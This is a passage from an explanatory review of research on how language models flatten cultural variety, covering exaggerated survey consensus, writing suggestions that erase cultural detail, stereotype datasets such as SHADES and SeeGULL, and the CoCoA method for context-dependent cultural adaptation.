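Pothugunta and Lalor call Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands "single-culture" countries, and Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States "multi-culture" ones. The labels are based on the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups, so they don't measure differences of region, religion or class.

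| Subject | Countries | Agreement with people's consensus | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Single-culture | .88 | +.121 |
| Corruption | Multi-culture | .80 | +.228 |
| Happiness and well-being | Single-culture | .36 | −.305 |
| Happiness and well-being | Multi-culture | .44 | −.031 |
| Science and technology | Single-culture | .48 | +.150 |
| Science and technology | Multi-culture | .36 | +.202 |

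On corruption, the models usually gave the same consensus answer as people but agreed on it more strongly, a pattern the researchers call consensus inflation. On happiness in single-culture countries, the models mostly failed to match people's answers and had a much weaker consensus. On science and technology, they agreed with one another more than people do, but usually on a different answer.

Across the 12 subjects and two groups of countries, the models' average consensus was stronger than people's in 18 of 24 cases. The exceptions included ethical values in both groups.

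The differences between subjects are less clear than they look. Each subject in the table has five listed questions, so a score of .36 means 9 matches out of 25 across five countries. A near miss counts the same as a completely wrong answer, and an exact match is much harder on the science questions, which use a ten-point scale, than on the corruption questions, which use a four-point one.

"Happiness" is also a misleading name for questions about how often a family has gone without food, medicine, shelter or a cash income, or felt unsafe from crime at home. Many people in Germany or Japan probably answer "never" to all five. The method compares respondents by correlation, which can't be calculated for someone who gives the same answer every time. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that the method handles very uniform answers poorly. The weak result on happiness may therefore be poor evidence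 of how well models represent well-being.

### Whether 60 sets of answers can represent a population

The 60 sets of answers are not equivalent to answers from 60 people, because they came from ten models, five of which belong to the Qwen family. Each model produced six sets, at temperature zero to minimize variation in its answers.

A small number of independent respondents can make a consensus look stronger. Suppose that on a long questionnaire, any two respondents' answers have a correlation of $r$. With $N$ respondents, the first factor explains

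$$r + \frac{1-r}{N}$$

of the variation. If $r$ is 0.3, this is 30 per cent for 1,000 people but 37 per cent for ten. Counting each of the ten six times leaves the figure at 37 per cent. Ten models that ignored the wording of the prompt would therefore seem to have a stronger consensus than 1,000 people, even if two models agreed no more than two people do.

That gap of .07 is more than half of the difference on corruption in single-culture countries. The real models did respond somewhat to the wording, which would reduce the distortion, but using only five questions could increase it. The researchers could check this by repeatedly drawing ten people from the survey and measuring their consensus in the same way.

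The comparison is still useful to researchers considering replacing survey respondents with a collection of models, because adding models and rewording the prompt didn't reliably reproduce the variety in people's answers. Larger models generally exaggerated agreement more, so increasing size alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. But to learn whether one model flattens the differences within a country, a researcher would need to ask it to answer many times as people of different ages, regions and faiths.

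### When models change what people write

The studies so far examine what models write on behalf of a group. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how a model's suggestions affect what people write for themselves. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with one key.

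The average similarity between the Indian and American texts, on a scale from −1 to 1, was .48 without suggestions and .54 with them. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unaided style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians', although both effects were small.

A classifier guessed writers' countries correctly 90.6 per cent of the time when they wrote without suggestions and 83.5 per cent when they wrote with them. In the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, the suggestions removed most of what the classifier could use. Its accuracy there fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, close to the 55 per cent it would have achieved by always guessing "Indian", since 36 of the 65 people who saw suggestions were Indian.

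The essays contain examples of this loss. One participant who wrote unaided about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family. Another, who accepted suggestions, wrote of "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which is accurate but could describe almost any festival. An unaided writer described biryani made in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served with date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices".

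Most writers didn't change their subject. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first as the favourite festival, but the share of Indians who chose it was almost the same with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). The way people described their choices changed more clearly.

The two Diwali essays in the experiment came from different people, so the second writer might not have mentioned Lakshmi anyway. The similarity test also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But participants who saw suggestions finished about a third faster, so many people would probably accept some loss of detail without noticing it.

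Models can also remove cultural detail when they rewrite text. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 model outputs based on text in different varieties of English, such as those of former British colonies. On average, the models removed about 10 per cent of the cultural markers, though they usually preserved the literal meaning. They removed politeness conventions, honorifics and words that express relationships almost twice as often as distinctive vocabulary. Asking the models to keep such features reduced the losses by 29 per cent.

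Models may describe places narrowly even when no one asks for a cultural perspective. Qadri and colleagues had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and raters marked the themes in each description. Eight of the ten cities with the most descriptions marked as cultural were in the West, while nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African cities were more likely to mention the economy than those of cities on other continents.

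The travel recommendations were narrow within regions too. Every recommendation for Northern Europe was London, and Southern Asia appeared mainly when the user mentioned spirituality. The model would be unlikely to recommend India to a traveller interested in architecture, even though it clearly had some information about Indian cities.

### Collecting stereotypes with the people who know them

A developer can't test for a stereotype without knowing that it exists. For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages to write down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. The group translated the statements into the other languages and recorded where people would recognise them. The resulting dataset contains 304 stereotypes from 37 regions. All the contributors are named as authors.

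SHADES pairs stereotypes with nearly identical contrasting statements. If $B$ is the part that both statements share at the start, $S$ the rest of the stereotype and $C$ the rest of the contrast, the bias score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\ln P(S \mid B) - \frac{1}{|C|}\ln P(C \mid B)$$

where $|S|$ and $|C|$ are the lengths in tokens. Suppose a model reads "Nail polish is for" and gives "girls" a probability of 20 per cent and "boys" 5 per cent. If each word is one token, the score is 1.39, and zero would mean no preference. The real statement about girls received some of the highest scores from both model families that the researchers examined in detail.

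A high score doesn't always mean that a model would endorse the stereotype. Mitchell and colleagues note that a model may assign a common saying a high probability simply because it appears often in the training text. Some statements also don't suit this kind of comparison. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) needed statements that name a group before a trait, so it could use 194 of the 304 in English and 158 in Chinese.

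SeeGULL has broader coverage because language models proposed the stereotypes. Jha and colleagues generated about 81,000 candidates and selected the most distinctive for each region. Three people in the region then judged whether each selected stereotype was a common belief there, regardless of their own views. At least one of the three people recognised the stereotype in 7,750 cases, but all three did in only 1,171.

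People from the same region who lived in North America often gave different answers from those living in the region. Two of the three in North America recognised the stereotype of Nepalese people as mountaineers, but none of the three in South Asia did. SeeGULL publishes every judgement instead of a majority verdict, so a developer can see who recognises a stereotype and where. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024) extends the method to 23 combinations of language and region.

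Both collections have gaps. SHADES doesn't cover Sub-Saharan Africa, and its paper acknowledges that it may miss stereotypes known to minorities within a region. SeeGULL can include only stereotypes that its models propose, and Jha and colleagues say that it doesn't replace work with communities. Good results also don't prove that a model is unbiased. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models can pass explicit tests and still have biased associations.

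*StereoTales* (2026) looks for stereotypes in stories by 23 models in ten languages instead of starting from a list, so it can reveal stereotypes that nobody thought to include. It found 1,580 associations between social groups and traits. The 247 people who rated these associations were all in the UK, and speakers of the other languages might judge them differently.

None of these collections would detect all flattening, because a model could avoid every listed stereotype and still describe one family's wedding customs as those of a whole country.

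### Reporting the spread as well as the average

To detect flattening, a developer needs to know what share of experts gave each answer, and the experts' region, faith or other relevant background if they agree to disclose it.

However, spread alone is a poor measure of quality. Suppose 55 per cent of people approve of one practice and 90 per cent approve of another, and three models are asked many times whether they approve of each.

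| Model | "Approve" on question 1 | "Approve" on question 2 | Most common answers right | Average gap from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the majority | 100% | 100% | Both | 27.5 points |
| Always splits evenly | 50% | 50% | Neither | 22.5 points |
| Knows roughly how opinion divides | 60% | 85% | Both | 5 points |

The model that splits evenly between the two practices has a smaller average gap than the one that follows the majority, although it has no information about either practice. Evaluators should therefore report both the gap and whether the model identifies the most common answer.

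In conversation, a model can describe the spread of answers in words. "Most families here do this, but many younger couples don't" is more useful than an average and takes only one more clause. The developer should base such statements on recorded answers, because a model can produce false claims about a younger generation's opinions just as it can about customs.

### Adapting only when the context calls for it

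Methods for reducing social bias often try to make a model treat groups alike in every context. That works badly for culture, because someone who asks for a Korean dessert drink should hear about *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, before espresso. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour local items when a sentence contains a cultural cue and to stay balanced otherwise.

The training uses the same two drinks in both kinds of sentence. One sentence begins "A representative Korean dessert drink" and the other "Alone at home, drinking". Let $s_l$ be the model's score for the local drink and $s_o$ its score for the other. With a cue, training minimises

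$$-\ln \sigma\left(\frac{s_l - s_o}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the model distinguishes the drinks. This quantity falls as sikhye pulls ahead of espresso. Without a cue, training minimises the squared difference between the two scores, and a further term limits how far that difference moves from its original value.

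The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western item ranks above the local one. The target is 0 with a cue and 50 without one. The table gives the Korean results for Llama 3.1 8B, including those for two earlier methods that Lee and colleagues adapted for comparison.

| Version | With a Korean cue (target 0) | Without a cue (target 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.0 | 49.4 |
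| BiasUnlearn | 47.0 | 49.3 |
| BiasEdit | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| CoCoA | 3.6 | 51.3 |

BiasEdit made the model prefer Korean items whether or not the sentence mentioned Korea, and BiasUnlearn changed almost nothing. Only CoCoA distinguished between the two cases. Across four models and ten languages, it reduced the average bias score from 43 to 24 when the sentence contained a cultural cue, while the score without a cue was 50.2.

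Lee and colleagues adjusted each score for how likely the model was to produce the item with no context, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that the model mentions both cultures equally often. If the original model was ten times as likely to produce "espresso" as "sikhye", equal adjusted scores would leave espresso ten times as likely. The adjustment isolates the effect of the sentence, but it can hide a default that the model already had.

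A target of 0 isn't always right when a sentence mentions a country, either. It is reasonable in this test because native speakers chose the sentences with cues on the basis that only local items fitted them. But Koreans drink espresso too, and a model that gave every Korean character in a story sikhye to drink would be stereotyping. Lee and colleagues treat a cue as either present or absent and compare local items only with Western ones. They also test only how models fill in blanks, so the method's effect on ordinary conversation is still unknown.

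### Neutral answers that hide a default culture

A developer worried about stereotypes may train a model to avoid mentioning culture. Its answers can then be bland, like the reply *AlignCultura* recommends about alcohol at family gatherings. They can also be misleading, because advice that names no culture may still follow one culture's customs, as the advice to open a birthday present at once does.

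While preparing their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ordinary suggestions with those it made when told to "Give American suggestions". The model was not neutral even without the instruction. Both versions defaulted to Western ideas and adapted only once the text supplied an Indian context.

A developer can check whether a model defaults to one culture by asking it a question without naming a country, then asking the same question about each of several countries. If the first answer closely matches the American one and gives no sign that customs differ, the model is presenting one culture's custom as universal.

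When the right answer depends on culture, the model can often ask the user. "Where is the party?" is usually less intrusive and more relevant than "What is your ethnicity?" But too many questions would be tiresome, so the model should ask only when the reply could change its advice.
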